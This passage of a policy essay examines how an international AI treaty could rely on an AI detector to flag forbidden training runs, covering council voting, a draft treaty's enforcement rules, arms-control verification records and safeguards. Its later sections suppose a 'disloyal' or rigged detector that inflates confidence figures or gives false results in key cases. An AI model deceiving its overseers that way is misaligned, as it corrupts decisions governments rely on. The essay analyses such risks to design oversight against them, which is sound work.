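When neither side's committed governments have enough votes to settle the outcome, the uncommitted ones decide it. Suppose a council of 15 needs eight votes for a penalty, five members always vote against the accused country, and four always protect it. The penalty passes if three of the other six find the detector's report convincing. If those six have no satellites or AI experts, they may have little besides the report on which to base their votes. The detector could then have a large influence on the outcome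 even though most of the council never deferred to it.

### What proposals for AI agreements provide

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for stopping the development of superintelligent AI. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. It would create an international agency with a technical secretariat to monitor compliance and an executive council of 15 states to judge violations. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, so none of them could block an inspection alone. An AI detector could do much of the monitoring, though the draft does not specifically call for one.

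An accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. The draft doesn't say how sure the council must be to find a violation. It requires "credible information" for an inspection but doesn't define the phrase.

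The draft also allows some enforcement before the council has judged anything. The agency could order a pause in a training run if monitoring showed worrying capabilities, and the draft doesn't require a council vote first. A single government with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project could sabotage or bomb the facility, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The draft describes this as a last resort, to be used only after sanctions and other milder steps except in emergencies. In an emergency, though, a frightened government might decide to attack on its own, based on a single report.

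Member states would have less to check than they do under the test-ban treaty. The agency would keep information about a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation, when it would give every member enough information to judge. For research restrictions, the council would receive compiled reports under Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Governments could therefore catch a false alarm about a declared run, but they would have no records to help them catch a mistaken clearance.

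Daley considers a narrower agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive limited records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request access when something did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. This would limit framing, because the secretariat could not choose a penalty to recommend. Daley leaves open who would settle ambiguous cases, and a secretariat governed by two rivals could easily deadlock over them.

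A joint secretariat would also be unusual for two countries. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements that includes 99 verification arrangements from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* (2026) that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements between two countries. International bodies were responsible for 21% of all arrangements but for nine of the 13 that involved challenge inspections, which follow a suspicion of cheating. Countries may trust a neutral body more when the inspection amounts to an accusation. These figures count what treaties provided for, so they don't show which inspectors caught more violations.

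Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, use the same database. They write that countries have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great-power patron. They therefore propose that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation.

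Automatic inspections would solve the problem of the powerful patron by giving the detector authority over who gets inspected. This may be acceptable for a measure that does limited harm, but there would be many inspections. In the earlier example of 10,000 sites, the detector sent 189 reports, of which 90 were true. If those sites were split between two countries, the draft treaty's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country per year would allow only 40 a year.

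### Which protections would survive a more capable detector

Sharing raw data with rival analysts works for nuclear tests partly because recordings of earthquakes contain few secrets. But Daley warns that data-centre records could reveal how a laboratory trains its models, or which sites do national-security work. An AI detector might also use far more data than human analysts could read.

The test-ban rule that lets governments install their own software could help with both problems. Each rival could place its own detector beside the sealed auditor, where it would read the same files and release only its findings. Governments could then analyze the files as fast as the main detector does. Smaller countries without advanced AI would still depend on someone else's system, and detectors trained in similar ways might miss the same violations.

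An accused government could also install a detector that always found nothing, and its rival could install one that always found a violation. Tests on staged violations and on sites known to be innocent would expose both, but probably not a detector rigged to give false results only in important cases. Requiring each detector to identify the exact records behind its finding would help, because the others could then repeat the calculation. People would still have to decide what to do when the detectors' results conflicted, but they would know which records to check.

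A standard of proof is hard to apply when the detector supplies the confidence figure. If a penalty requires 80% confidence, a disloyal detector can report 81%. A rule about the kind of evidence required would work better. For example, a treaty could forbid penalties unless a source outside the detector's control supported its report. People could apply this rule however capable the detector became, provided they could understand the other source.

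The treaty would also have to specify who must prove what. In Iran's case, the agency's inability to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted counted against the country. This is reasonable when the country holds the missing records and refuses to produce them, but it would be unfair if the accusation came from a detector whose reasoning nobody could follow, because an innocent country would not know what to disprove.

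A right to reply likewise depends on the accused country learning the exact claim before governments decide. Iran says the agency skipped this step. A faster detector would not necessarily shorten the deadline, but it could send more reports than a government's staff could answer. The accused country could use its own AI to help draft replies and find the relevant records.

Delay is more dangerous for AI than for nuclear tests. Test-ban inspectors may search an area for up to 130 days because an underground explosion leaves lasting traces, but someone can delete a computer log in seconds. A treaty could require a country to preserve its records as soon as the detector reports a violation. This would be justified even if most reports were false, because it would burden an innocent country very little.

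Graduated and reversible measures depend least on people understanding the detector, because they make its mistakes less harmful. But they can be too slow. The draft treaty rates an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at 990 trillion calculations per second. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 calculations in about 70 hours, so a run could pass the limit before the accused country's five days to explain were over.

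Letting the detector pause a run automatically would solve this, but it would give the detector a power that the separation of roles was meant to deny it. A compromise would be an automatic pause that expires after ten days unless governments vote to extend it, with a limit on repeated pauses for the same site. The draft already has a similar rule for emergency changes to its computing limits, which lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

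The test-ban treaty has the opposite rule for inspections already under way, which continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. When rival governments can't agree, the default decides the outcome. If a pause continues by default, a divided council leaves the detector's decision in place. A guilty country can end a pause that expires by default if it has enough allies to prevent a majority from voting to extend it.
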